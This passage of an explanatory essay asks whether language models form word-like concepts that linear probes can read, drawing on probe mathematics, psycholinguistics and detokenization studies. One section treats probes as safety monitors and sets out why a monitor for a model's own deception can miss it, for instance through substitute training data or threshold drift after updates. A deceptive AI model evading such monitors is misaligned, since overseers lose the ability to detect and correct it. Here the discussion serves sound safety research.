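# Word-like concepts in language models and whether probes can read them

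## What does a concept probe measure, and what does it assume?

A concept probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and outputs a score for a concept that a person has named, such as deception, positive sentiment or the French language. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear form in 2016 to study the layers of neural networks. Developers have since used probes as monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes designed to detect cyberattack requests among the prompts users send to Google's Gemini models. Probes suit monitoring because the model already computes its internal state, so a probe adds almost no computation.

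Reading the score as a measure of deception assumes that the model has an internal state corresponding to the human word "deception". This matching assumption is not obviously true even of people, because their stored vocabulary (the mental lexicon) includes pieces of words and whole phrases as well as words, and their concepts often have no word.

### From text to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which come from a fixed set and may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For example, the word "table" can enter as one token or as "ta" and "ble" (Busigin and Pinter, 2026, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, using the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token position at one layer is called an activation. Llama 2-7B, which Meta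 released in 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

Two numbers can locate a point on a sheet of paper, and 4,096 numbers can locate a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property is thought to vary. If the activations for French sentences are consistently to one side of those for English sentences, the line from the English average to the French average is a candidate direction for French.

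### The linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total up or down, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts, labels each one 1 (concept present) or 0 (absent), runs them through the language model and saves the activations, often averaged over the tokens of a text. An algorithm then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a text with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text with label 0.

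These classifiers can be very small. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one for each of six moral categories at each layer of a model with 2,048 numbers per activation. Each probe had 2,048 weights and a bias, and was trained on 64 labelled sentences. With so many more weights than sentences, a probe can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, so only its score on new sentences is meaningful.

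Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and −1 if the review criticises it, and the second is the same for the food. To train a probe for praise of the service, a researcher labels 20 reviews, ten that praise the service and ten that criticise it. As in real reviews, the two opinions usually agree, here in 18 of the 20.

Start with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so that p = 0.5 for every review. One training step of size 1 adds to w the average of (label − p)·h, and to b the average of (label − p). On the first number every review contributes +0.5. On the second, 18 reviews contribute +0.5 and two contribute −0.5, which averages to 0.4. The bias stays at 0. The probe now has w = (0.5, 0.4) and gives these results:

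| Review | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises service and food | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Praises service, criticises food | (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Criticises service, praises food | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Criticises service and food | (−1, −1) | −0.9 | 0.29 |

With a cut-off at p = 0.5, the probe classifies every review correctly. But rewriting only the remarks about food changes the score by 0.8, almost as much as the 1.0 change from rewriting only the remarks about service. If the opinions about food and service had agreed in only half of the training reviews, the weight on food would have been exactly zero.

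### What accuracy leaves open

The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, every positive review scores above every negative one, so the AUROC is 1. A probe with w = (0.5, 0), which gives the food no weight, also has an AUROC of 1. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes the general point that if T is the target, N is a correlated nuisance and α is between 0 and 1, the scores T and T + αN rank positives above negatives equally well, but only T + αN changes when N does.

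More training steps would shrink the share of food in the toy example, because the two mixed reviews come to dominate the remaining error. But Klein's evidence suggests that much of the problem survives in fully trained probes on real activations. Klein trained linear readouts for service sentiment on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, using reviews in which food sentiment matched service sentiment 90% of the time, and then applied edits that changed only the food opinion. Among readouts whose AUROC was statistically indistinguishable from the best one's, these edits shifted the "service" score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between praised and criticised service in one model, and by 0.25 to 0.63 in the other.

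The nuisance property need not be naturally related to the target. Writing in the first person has no relation to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, yet when Klein built a training set in which the two were correlated, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the sentiment score by up to a quarter of the gap between the classes. Breaking the correlation in the training data removed most of the systematic effect, but some remained for service and food, whose directions are already close together in the models. So a probe measures whatever mixture of properties separated the labels in its training set. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, aptly call the subspaces that probes pick out "operational definitions of concepts".

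AUROC also doesn't measure how well a probe works at a particular threshold, which matters more to whoever runs the monitor. A monitor needs a threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of negative cases that score above it. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless prompts set off 10,000 false alarms. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore reports both AUROC and the share of positives a probe catches at a false positive rate of 1%.

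A probe's false positive rate can rise sharply while its AUROC barely changes. If we add 0.2 to every score in the table above, the ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is still 1. But reviews that praise only the food now score 0.1, which is above the threshold of 0, and the false positive rate on the twenty reviews rises from zero to 10%. Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds for harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a public update of it without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

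### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for using a weighted sum of activation numbers to pick out a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. This idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier models attached to single words. Researchers noticed in 2013 that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives nearly the same result as subtracting the list for "king" from the list for "queen".

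Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the idea its best-known formal treatment, which they presented at a conference in 2024. They separated three meanings of "linear". Word pairs that differ only in the concept may all differ along one direction; a linear probe may be able to measure the concept; and adding a vector to the activation may change the concept in the output while leaving other concepts alone. They then proved links between the three. The link to probes is short. A language model scores each candidate next word y by the product λ·γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector belonging to the word, and it turns the scores into probabilities in such a way that

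log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If every male–female pair differs along one shared direction γ̄, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ·γ̄, which is a linear probe. Park and colleagues also noticed a problem with ordinary probes. If French training text were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly measure maleness as well. Their method would avoid this because it builds the probe from word pairs.

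The proof covers only the last layer, but most probing happens in the middle of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which counted 447 papers using that phrase in 2025 alone, raises this objection and several others. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, all the properties a model uses are linear directions. There are counterexamples, since days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in some models, and numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for these models, but accepts that directions approximate many human-interpretable properties well. The weak version, that some properties are linear directions, can't be refuted because it doesn't specify in advance which ones.

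The circles do not settle whether each concept has a single direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that they can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs properties that each have a single direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers curved structure from small sets of single-direction parts, including twelve for months.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probe weights and the vectors people add to activations look alike in code but behave differently when the activations are rescaled. In the restaurant example, the average positive review minus the average negative one is (2, 1.6). If we double the second number in every activation, that difference becomes (2, 3.2), but the probe weights must change from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.2) to keep the same output. The difference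 and the weights pointed the same way before the rescaling and no longer do, though the reviews and the information in the activations are the same. Finding a probe is therefore not the same as finding the vector that would change the model's output.

Lee and colleagues want the hypothesis stated separately for each combination of model, layer, property and set of texts, as the claim that some linear readout has an average error below a set tolerance. Whether the model uses what the readout recovers is a separate claim that needs its own experiment. In that form the hypothesis is testable, and it has proved true for many combinations and false for others. It no longer justifies a general practice of training a linear probe and assuming that the concept was there.

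### Tokens, words and concepts

"Table" is one word even if a model's tokenizer splits it into "ta" and "ble". Neither token has anything to do with furniture, so the model has to combine them into a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization. "Black hole" is two words but one lexical item, a unit that a speaker stores with its own meaning. Knowing "black" and "hole" doesn't tell someone that the phrase refers to a collapsed star. Lexical items can also be smaller than words, like the "-er" in "teacher".

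A concept is a representation that groups cases together for thought or action, and it doesn't depend on a particular name. Physicists wrote of "frozen stars" and "collapsed stars" before "black hole" caught on in the 1960s, but they were thinking about much the same thing. A feature is a direction that an algorithm finds by splitting activations into many parts without using labels. A person then reads the texts on which the feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "black holes", which may or may not fit well.

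### Five claims in one assumption

The matching assumption bundles together five claims, and a model could satisfy some of them while failing the rest.

1. The model has one state for the concept. It might have several that share a human label, or none. The six moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson found had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A single probe for "moral content" would be averaging over related but distinct things.

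2. The boundaries of that state agree with the human term. Lee and colleagues recount a telling case from a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model had the board all along, divided up differently from the way the researchers first described it.

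3. The state is the same whatever words express the concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for "this is an evaluation" from 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Directions from one pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, and directions from different pairs only 0.37. Noël takes this as a fact about the method of finding directions, and leaves open whether models represent being evaluated.

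4. A simple readout recovers it. This is the linear representation hypothesis for the case at hand. A linear probe can separate the weekend from the working week on a circle of days, but no single direction gives the order of the days all the way round. Making the readout more powerful brings its own problem, since it may memorise the answer for each word, which researchers check for with control tasks that use random labels.

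5. The model's behaviour depends on it. Information can sit in an activation without affecting the output. As Wang and colleagues note, a successful probe does not show that the model relies on what the probe recovers; for that, someone has to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Safety monitors differ in how much they rely on these claims. A filter for cyberattack prompts only needs to detect something that reliably correlates with an attack in actual use. Even that is hard, as Kramár and colleagues found when probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. A monitor for deception by the model itself needs all five claims to hold. Developers may have few or no verified examples of such deception, so they train on substitutes, such as lies written on request. The results carry over only if the substitutes and real deception share a state that has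 the right boundaries, persists when the wording changes and can be read by a simple probe. The monitor will also miss any deception that doesn't involve that state. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that this kind of monitoring assumes a misaligned model forms "coherent, detectable representations" of its state and goals. Whether models do so is still disputed.

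## How do people store and retrieve words?

Linguists have no definition of "word" that works across languages. In *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, Haspelmath (2011) examined ten grammatical criteria and found that none, alone or combined, picks out the units people write between spaces. The best-known criterion defines a word as the smallest unit that can stand alone as an utterance. "Money" qualifies because it can answer a question. But "firewater" fails the test because "fire" and "water" can each stand alone, while "a flower" passes because "a" can't. Defining words by where a speaker could pause doesn't work either, because speakers of Dalabon, an Australian language, sometimes pause in the middle of a long verb.

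When people who can read are asked what the words of their language are, their answers mostly reflect how they were taught to spell. Haspelmath cites an experiment with six speakers of Kharia, a language of India, who were literate in Hindi. They disagreed about the number of words in each of the twelve test sentences, and their counts for one sentence ranged from one to four. In *wordhood*, a reply on a linguists' mailing list, Dryer (2017) accepted the criticism of grammatical criteria but pointed out that descriptions of languages mostly use sound patterns to identify words. Sound patterns can also conflict, as in Turkish, where stress and vowel harmony mark out different units.

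Psychologists are interested in what people store in memory, and a stored lexical item such as "spill the beans" need not be a word by any of these criteria. Anyone looking for "the word-level state" in a person or a language model therefore has to specify the unit first, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have found it.

### How psychologists measure retrieval

People find a familiar word in a fraction of a second and are aware only of the result, so most of the evidence about how they do it comes from small differences in response time. In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* (2020) gives the example of "PENICL" and "EPNCIL". People should take longer to reject "PENICL" because it looks more like the stored word "PENCIL".

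People respond faster to common words than to rare ones in many tasks. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (Lõo, Tavast and colleagues, 2025) describes two explanations of this frequency effect, both of which treat the mental lexicon as a kind of dictionary. Forster proposed in 1976 that people search through the entries in order, starting with the most common. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed in 1981 that each word has a resting level of activation that rises with use, so people need less input to recognise a common word.

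Priming experiments measure how one word affects the response to the next. People recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after an unrelated word, which suggests that reading "doctor" partly activates "nurse". In masked priming, the first word appears for a few hundredths of a second next to a meaningless pattern, so most people can't report it or plan around it. Lukatela and Turvey (1994), in *Visual Lexical Access Is Initially Phonological*, found that people read "toad" aloud faster after "towed", which sounds the same. The effect appeared at intervals of 30, 60 and 250 milliseconds between the two words and didn't depend on whether people could identify the first one. Masked priming is also the main tool for testing whether readers split words like "teacher" into parts.

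These methods have limits. Lexical decision includes a judgement that nobody makes in ordinary reading, and what a task can measure depends on when people do it. Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, distinguish tasks that people do during a sentence, which can measure the process of retrieval, from tasks they do afterwards, which measure only its outcome.

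### From concept to sound

A listener has to get from sounds to a meaning, and a speaker has to do the reverse. *Lexical access* (Cutler, 2002) notes that researchers dispute whether the two processes use the same store of words. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) gives the most detailed account of speaking.

1. Concept. The speaker settles on a concept that the language has a word for, here ESCORT. Related concepts such as ACCOMPANY become active too.

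2. Lemma. Each active concept passes activation to its lemma, the word's grammatical entry. The lemma for "escort" specifies a verb that takes a subject and an object, with slots for features such as tense and number. It contains nothing about sound. Lemmas compete, and the chance of selecting one in the next brief moment is its activation divided by the total for all active lemmas. If "escort" has 6 units of activation and two rivals have 2 each, the chance is 0.6.

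3. Morphemes. The selected lemma and its grammatical features lead to the morphemes "escort" and "-ing".

4. Sounds. The speaker retrieves the sounds of each morpheme in order and groups them into syllables, "e-scor-ting". The last syllable takes its "t" from one morpheme and the rest from the other, so the speaker must work out the syllables on the spot. They can't all come ready-made with the stored verb.

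5. Articulation. Each syllable calls up a pattern of movements for the mouth and throat.

In this theory, a lemma passes activation to its sounds only after the speaker has selected it. Dell's 1986 model also has several stages, but activation can flow back from sounds to words. This feedback would help explain why slips of the tongue so often resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound.

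If either model is broadly right, the phrase "the representation of *escort*" is ambiguous even for one person. It could refer to the concept, the grammatical entry or the sound form, and a person can retrieve one of these without another.

### When the word won't come

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone feels sure they know a word but can't produce it. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that this happens about once a week, and that people find the word during the episode about half the time.

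Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, induced the state by reading 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism". Students who felt close to a word guessed its number of syllables and first letter, and listed other words that had come to mind. For "sampan", words with a similar sound included "Saipan" and "sarong", and words with a similar meaning included "barge" and "houseboat". The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. The researchers could check the answers in 233 of them, because the student either recognised the target when it was read out or recalled a different word they had been trying to find.

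| | Same number of syllables as the target | Same first letter as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct guesses | 57% | 57% |
| Words the student thought similar in sound | 48% | 49% |
| Words the student thought similar in meaning | 20% | 8% |

The bottom row is a rough baseline, since Brown and McNeill didn't know how often pure guessing would succeed. The students clearly knew the meaning but could recall only parts of the word's form. So a person can have a concept and know there is a word for it, but be unable to retrieve the word.

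Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the state as a feeling about retrieval. The feeling can be wrong, and in the other 127 cases no target was found to check it against. But there is also evidence beyond the feeling. *Higher physical fitness levels are associated with less language decline* (2018) found that older adults have more of these states than young adults and can correctly report less about the word's sound during them. Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, showed 80 adults famous faces and places and linked the state to names that people had learned later in life and retrieved less often. That pattern would fit a weak connection between a word's meaning and its sound. The rival explanation is that similar-sounding words interfere, and *The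 Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (2025) describes the debate between the two as long-standing.

The evidence for a separate lemma, a grammatical entry between concept and sound, is much weaker than the evidence that meaning is separate from form. Levelt's theory implies that a speaker who is stuck at the sound stage should still know the word's grammar. Italian nouns have a gender, and speakers can often report the gender of a noun they can't say. *A Review on Grammatical Gender Agreement in Speech Production* cites this as evidence for separate storage, but also lists contrary cases, including Hebrew-speaking patients with brain damage who lose the gender along with the noun. Caramazza and Miozzo raised a more serious problem in 1997. Some of their Italian speakers could report the first sound of a missing word but not its gender,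 which shouldn't happen if speakers can reach the sound only through the lemma.

People can also know a word's form without knowing its meaning. New Zealanders who don't speak Māori hear it often, and *Exploring the role of meaning in non-Māori speakers' 'proto-lexicon'* (2026) estimates that they implicitly know over a thousand Māori words or word parts. They can actively use only about 70.

### What happens when a word has two meanings

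*Learning about the meanings of ambiguous words* (2022) reports that over 80% of common English words have more than one dictionary definition, so listeners constantly have to choose between meanings. In 1979, Swinney tested whether they also consider the wrong ones. He and a colleague had earlier found that a sentence strongly favoring one meaning removed the usual delay after an ambiguous word, suggesting that listeners never considered the irrelevant meaning. Swinney suspected that they had considered it, but that the earlier test came too late to detect this.

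The new method combined hearing and sight. Swinney, Onifer and colleagues (1979) had found, in *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities*, that hearing a word speeds up decisions about a related word on a screen. This lets the experimenter choose exactly when to test. Listeners heard about a man who found "spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in his room. Just as the word "bugs" ended, a string of letters appeared, and they decided whether it was a word. They responded faster to "ant" than to an unrelated word such as "sew". They also responded faster to "spy", which is related to the hidden-microphone meaning, even though the sentence had already ruled that meaning out. Onifer and Swinney reported that when the string appeared four syllables later, only words related to the insect meaning, such as "ant", still got faster responses.

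Swinney concluded that listeners briefly activate every meaning of a word, whatever the context, before selecting one. Under this hypothesis, called exhaustive access, the word's form alone determines which meanings are retrieved.

Swinney's listeners might still have retrieved one meaning at a time. The two meanings of his words were roughly equally common, so each listener might have started with whichever was more familiar and gone on to the other only if the first didn't fit. If half the listeners started with the insect and half with the microphone, the average would look as if everyone had retrieved both. To test this, Onifer and Swinney chose 16 words with one meaning much more common than the other. In a pretest, 89% of people on average gave the common meaning first. The critical sentences favoured that meaning, so listeners who stopped at the first meaning that fitted would never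 reach the rare one. But at the end of the ambiguous word, listeners still responded faster to words related to either meaning. After 1.5 seconds, they responded faster only to words related to the meaning that fitted.

Later work has weakened the claim that context has no influence on the first step. *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity* (2024) describes the main alternatives. In the reordered access model, context can make a meaning available sooner, but a very common meaning still becomes active even when the context favors a rare one. In the selective account, a strong enough context can keep the common meaning from becoming active. *Processing Homophones Interactively* (2018) concluded that decades of research had produced no definitive answer. People also retrieve a meaning more easily for a while after they have recently understood a word that way, such as "crane" as a bird. The evidence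 better supports a weaker version of Swinney's finding, that people often activate a meaning they don't end up using, than the claim that they always activate every meaning.

This is a problem for any readout of what someone means by a word. Just after "bugs", a test for spy-related meaning could be positive for a person who never had spies in mind, and a second later it would be negative.

### A lexicon without entries

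Everything so far assumes that there are entries to retrieve. Elman (2009), in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones*, argued that people have knowledge of words but no store of them. His model was a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and learns to predict the next word. Its internal state after word t is

h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1)),

where x(t) is the current word, h(t−1) is the state after the previous word, W and U are learned weights, and f squashes each number into a fixed range. After training, states for nouns cluster apart from states for verbs, and animals cluster apart from foods, though nobody labelled any of them. A word in this system is an input that moves the network from one state to another, and where it ends up depends on where it started. A defender of the lexicon could reply that W·x(t) is the same list of numbers every time a word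 appears, and so is a kind of entry. But that list has no effect except through the rest of the network.

Today's language models have a different architecture, but they train on much the same task and also start from a fixed list of numbers for each token.

Elman's evidence that people work this way is that context quickly changes what they expect. People read "arena" aloud faster after the phrase "was skating", but not reliably so after "had skated", presumably because an event in progress brings its location to mind and a finished one doesn't. "The mechanic checked the spelling" produced a larger N400, a brain response to unexpected words, than "The journalist checked the spelling". People expected someone to cut different things with scissors than with a saw, and expected a shopper to save different things depending on whether the story was about a disaster or a sale. Three of these studies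 were unpublished when Elman wrote.

A dictionary entry for "cut" could list surgeons, lumberjacks, scissors and saws, but it could not list every situation that might matter. Elman saw three options: put only general facts in the lexicon, put everything in, or put nothing in. He chose to put nothing in. He conceded that a small lexicon of general facts would fit his data if it could exchange information with the rest of a person's knowledge fast enough. He rejected that option because he doubted that anyone could separate facts about a word from facts about the world.

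Baayen and colleagues have developed a version that makes numerical predictions, the Discriminative Lexicon Model. It has one list of numbers for the form of each word and another for its meaning, and it learns a mapping between them. Lõo and colleagues illustrate the form side with "cup", "cut" and "cub", split into overlapping groups of three letters, with # for the edge of a word. "Cup" becomes #cu, cup and up#. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the meanings of the three words are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that map every form to its meaning are these:

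| Letter group | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| #cu | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cup, up# | 0.4 each | −0.1 each | −0.1 each |
| cut, ut# | −0.1 each | 0.4 each | −0.1 each |
| cub, ub# | −0.1 each | −0.1 each | 0.4 each |

Adding the rows for #cu, cup and up# gives (1, 0, 0), the meaning of "cup". The group #cu does not distinguish between the three meanings, because all three words contain it. With a real vocabulary the fit is only approximate, and versions that weight words by their frequency learn common words more accurately. The frequency effect then comes from the accuracy of the mapping, without a search order or a resting level. Each number in the meaning is a weighted sum, like the one a linear probe computes.

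The model still relies partly on a dictionary-like list, because its training data contain a row for every word and the meanings usually come from word embeddings already computed for each word. But it has no separate entry that a person must find before the meaning becomes available.

*From Lexicon to Flexicon* (Libben, 2022) takes a position in between, in which people store units in memory, but these units change with experience and with the task.

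### What would separate the two views

Many of the standard effects fit both a mental dictionary and a learned mapping. A learned mapping can produce frequency effects and priming, and a dictionary can produce fast context effects if its entries connect quickly to other knowledge. Even Swinney's result fits both. A wrong meaning would be briefly active if a word's entry opened regardless of context, but a network could behave the same way if the current word initially had more influence than the sentence before it.

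Neither approach has consistently predicted response times better. Milin, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Discrimination in lexical decision*, found that measures from a learning model predicted English lexical decision times better than word frequency and similarity of form alone. Lõo and colleagues recorded one Estonian speaker reading words aloud. Traditional predictors such as frequency fitted most measures somewhat better than the learned mapping, but the two did equally well for the total time the speaker spent looking at a word. In *Is deeper always better?* (2025), deep networks, which are more powerful than linear mappings, predicted average lexical decision times better but the times of individual trials worse. Because frequency is a count of past experience, a good fit for frequency is not evidence for entries.

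People can know word forms without knowing their meanings, as in the New Zealand case. This is evidence against a theory in which word knowledge consists only of mappings from form to meaning, but not against networks in general, because a network that predicts sounds could learn which sequences are familiar without learning what they mean.

A better test is how learning about one word affects others. In the example above, suppose new experience corrects the meaning of "cup" and the standard error-correcting rule adjusts its three letter groups equally. "Cut" shares one of the three, so its predicted meaning should shift in the same direction by a third as much. A dictionary that updates only the entry for "cup" predicts no such shift. *How trial-to-trial learning shapes mappings in the mental lexicon* (Heitmeier et al., 2023) simulates lexical decision with a model that learns from each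 trial in this way. A fair test would compare such a model with a dictionary model whose entries can also change from trial to trial, using words that share letters but not meanings. If responses to "cut" moved by the predicted amount, and similarity of form alone couldn't explain it, the idea that words have separate entries would be hard to defend.

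## Do language models build word-sized units from tokens?

Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. A model can assemble words and phrases from such pieces, a process called detokenization. Researchers call the words and phrases it can assemble its implicit vocabulary, or inner lexicon. They disagree about whether the model stores an entry for each one, as they do about whether people do.

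A probe usually reads the activation at one token position, or an average over several. If the model never forms a state for the whole word, a probe can't recover the word's meaning from any single position.

### Token information fades at the end of a word

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained a separate set of linear probes for each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Given the activation at one position, one probe identified the token there, another identified the token before it, and so on. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Star" and "Wars" fell sharply in the early layers, but it didn't fall like this at "Star" or at most other tokens. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

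Feucht and colleagues called this erasure and interpreted it as a sign that the model replaces the tokens with a representation of the whole item. They used it to score sequences of tokens. The score rises when the probes become less confident between layers 1 and 9 about tokens inside the sequence, and falls when they become less confident about tokens outside it. In an article about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences were "dramatic" and "twists". Across 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, and 45% of them were multi-token words or names. Although erasure is clear on average, the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles, and it did worse on Llama-3-8B.

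The name "erasure" may also be misleading, because a linear probe can fail even if the information is still present in a different form. Later experiments on the same model suggest that this is what happens.

### Recovering a word from its last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual position so that "ing", for example, still came last. A classifier then labelled the activation at the last token as a word or nonword, based on its four nearest neighbours in the training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%.

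Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model recognises whole words and doesn't just track which tokens often occur together. The 61% is weaker support for this than it seems, because by the last token the model has processed more of the sequence and so has more information about whether it is familiar. The test also doesn't involve meaning. New Zealanders who know the forms of Māori words but not their meanings might well pass a similar one.

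Kaplan and colleagues next tried to identify the word from the model's activations. They artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation at "ts" with the input embedding (the list of numbers the model starts from) of each token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When typos caused the split, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

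Most rare words have no token of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model put it into words. The prompt told the model to repeat a word twice, with only the activation from the word's last token in place of the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with the activation from at least one layer.

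So in the early layers, where linear probes lose track of the separate tokens, the model can often still output the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the model can use these states as input. Without changing the rest of the model, they converted the states into new vocabulary entries, which cut the number of tokens in three text collections by 10.5% to 14.5% with little loss of accuracy.

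The model may also have units for the remaining 23% of words that the readout failed to recover. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on names, using a trained vector in place of a written instruction. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from the last token alone. The best result for random three-token sequences was 9%, so the models weren't simply recalling the preceding tokens. One model's score for names rose from 64% to 93% when it could also look back at the original sentence, in which case the last token doesn't need to hold the whole spelling of a name like "Mandelbrot".

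How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had. As with people, a frequency effect is consistent with either stored entries or a learned mapping.

### Two ways to split "advanced"

Anyone who wants to measure how well a model has rebuilt a word needs something to compare the result with. Busigin and Pinter used words that exist as single tokens and split them artificially, so the model's own state for the intact word could serve as the reference. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity

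cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a is the activation at the last token of the split word, b is the activation for the single token, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. They measured both at layer 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers.

When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same next tokens as after the unsplit word, such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet". The second split nevertheless looks more sensible to a human reader, because it leaves the familiar word "advance" intact.

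Busigin and Pinter measured the difference in predictions by the KL divergence, Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)], where p(y) is the probability of next token y after the intact word and q(y) is its probability after the split. It is zero when the predictions are identical, and for "ad|vanced" it was 0.05. Three more words show the same pattern:

| Input | Canonicity | KL divergence | Most likely next token |
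|---|---|---|---|
| shown | | | "in" |
| sh, own | 0.96 | 0.06 | "in" |
| show, n | 0.29 | 4.51 | "ights" |
| cried | | | "out" |
| c, ried | 0.92 | 0.27 | "out" |
| cr, ied | 0.29 | 4.26 | "ie" |
| median | | | "household" |
| med, ian | 0.92 | 0.31 | "et" |
| media, n | 0.26 | 5.85 | "ation" |

Busigin and Pinter picked these extreme cases from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits. Across all the words, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

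In ordinary text, the tokenizer would never split a correctly spelled "advanced" in either of these ways. Still, the third claim in the matching assumption was that a concept produces the same state whatever words express it. Here the state can change enough to alter what the model predicts next, even though the word and its spelling stay the same.

### Where the model joins the pieces

In each layer of these models, attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the activation at each position separately. Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits to find out what attention and the MLP each contribute.

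In the first design, the two splits share their last token. "Po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err|or" only 0.48. The activation at "or" starts out the same in both, so the difference must come from the first token, which can affect that position only through attention. In the second design, the splits share their first token, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention then brings almost the same signal to the second position, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second token.

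The experiment itself used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another. For the first design it works like this:

1. Run the model on "po|or" and save the output of one part of one layer at "or".
2. Run the model on "err|or", and replace the output of the same part at "or" with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish, and measure how close the state at layer 30 is to the state for the intact word "poor".

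On average, the similarity to the first word was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with a patch to the attention output of layer 1, and 0.91 for the successful split itself. The patch therefore closed

(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

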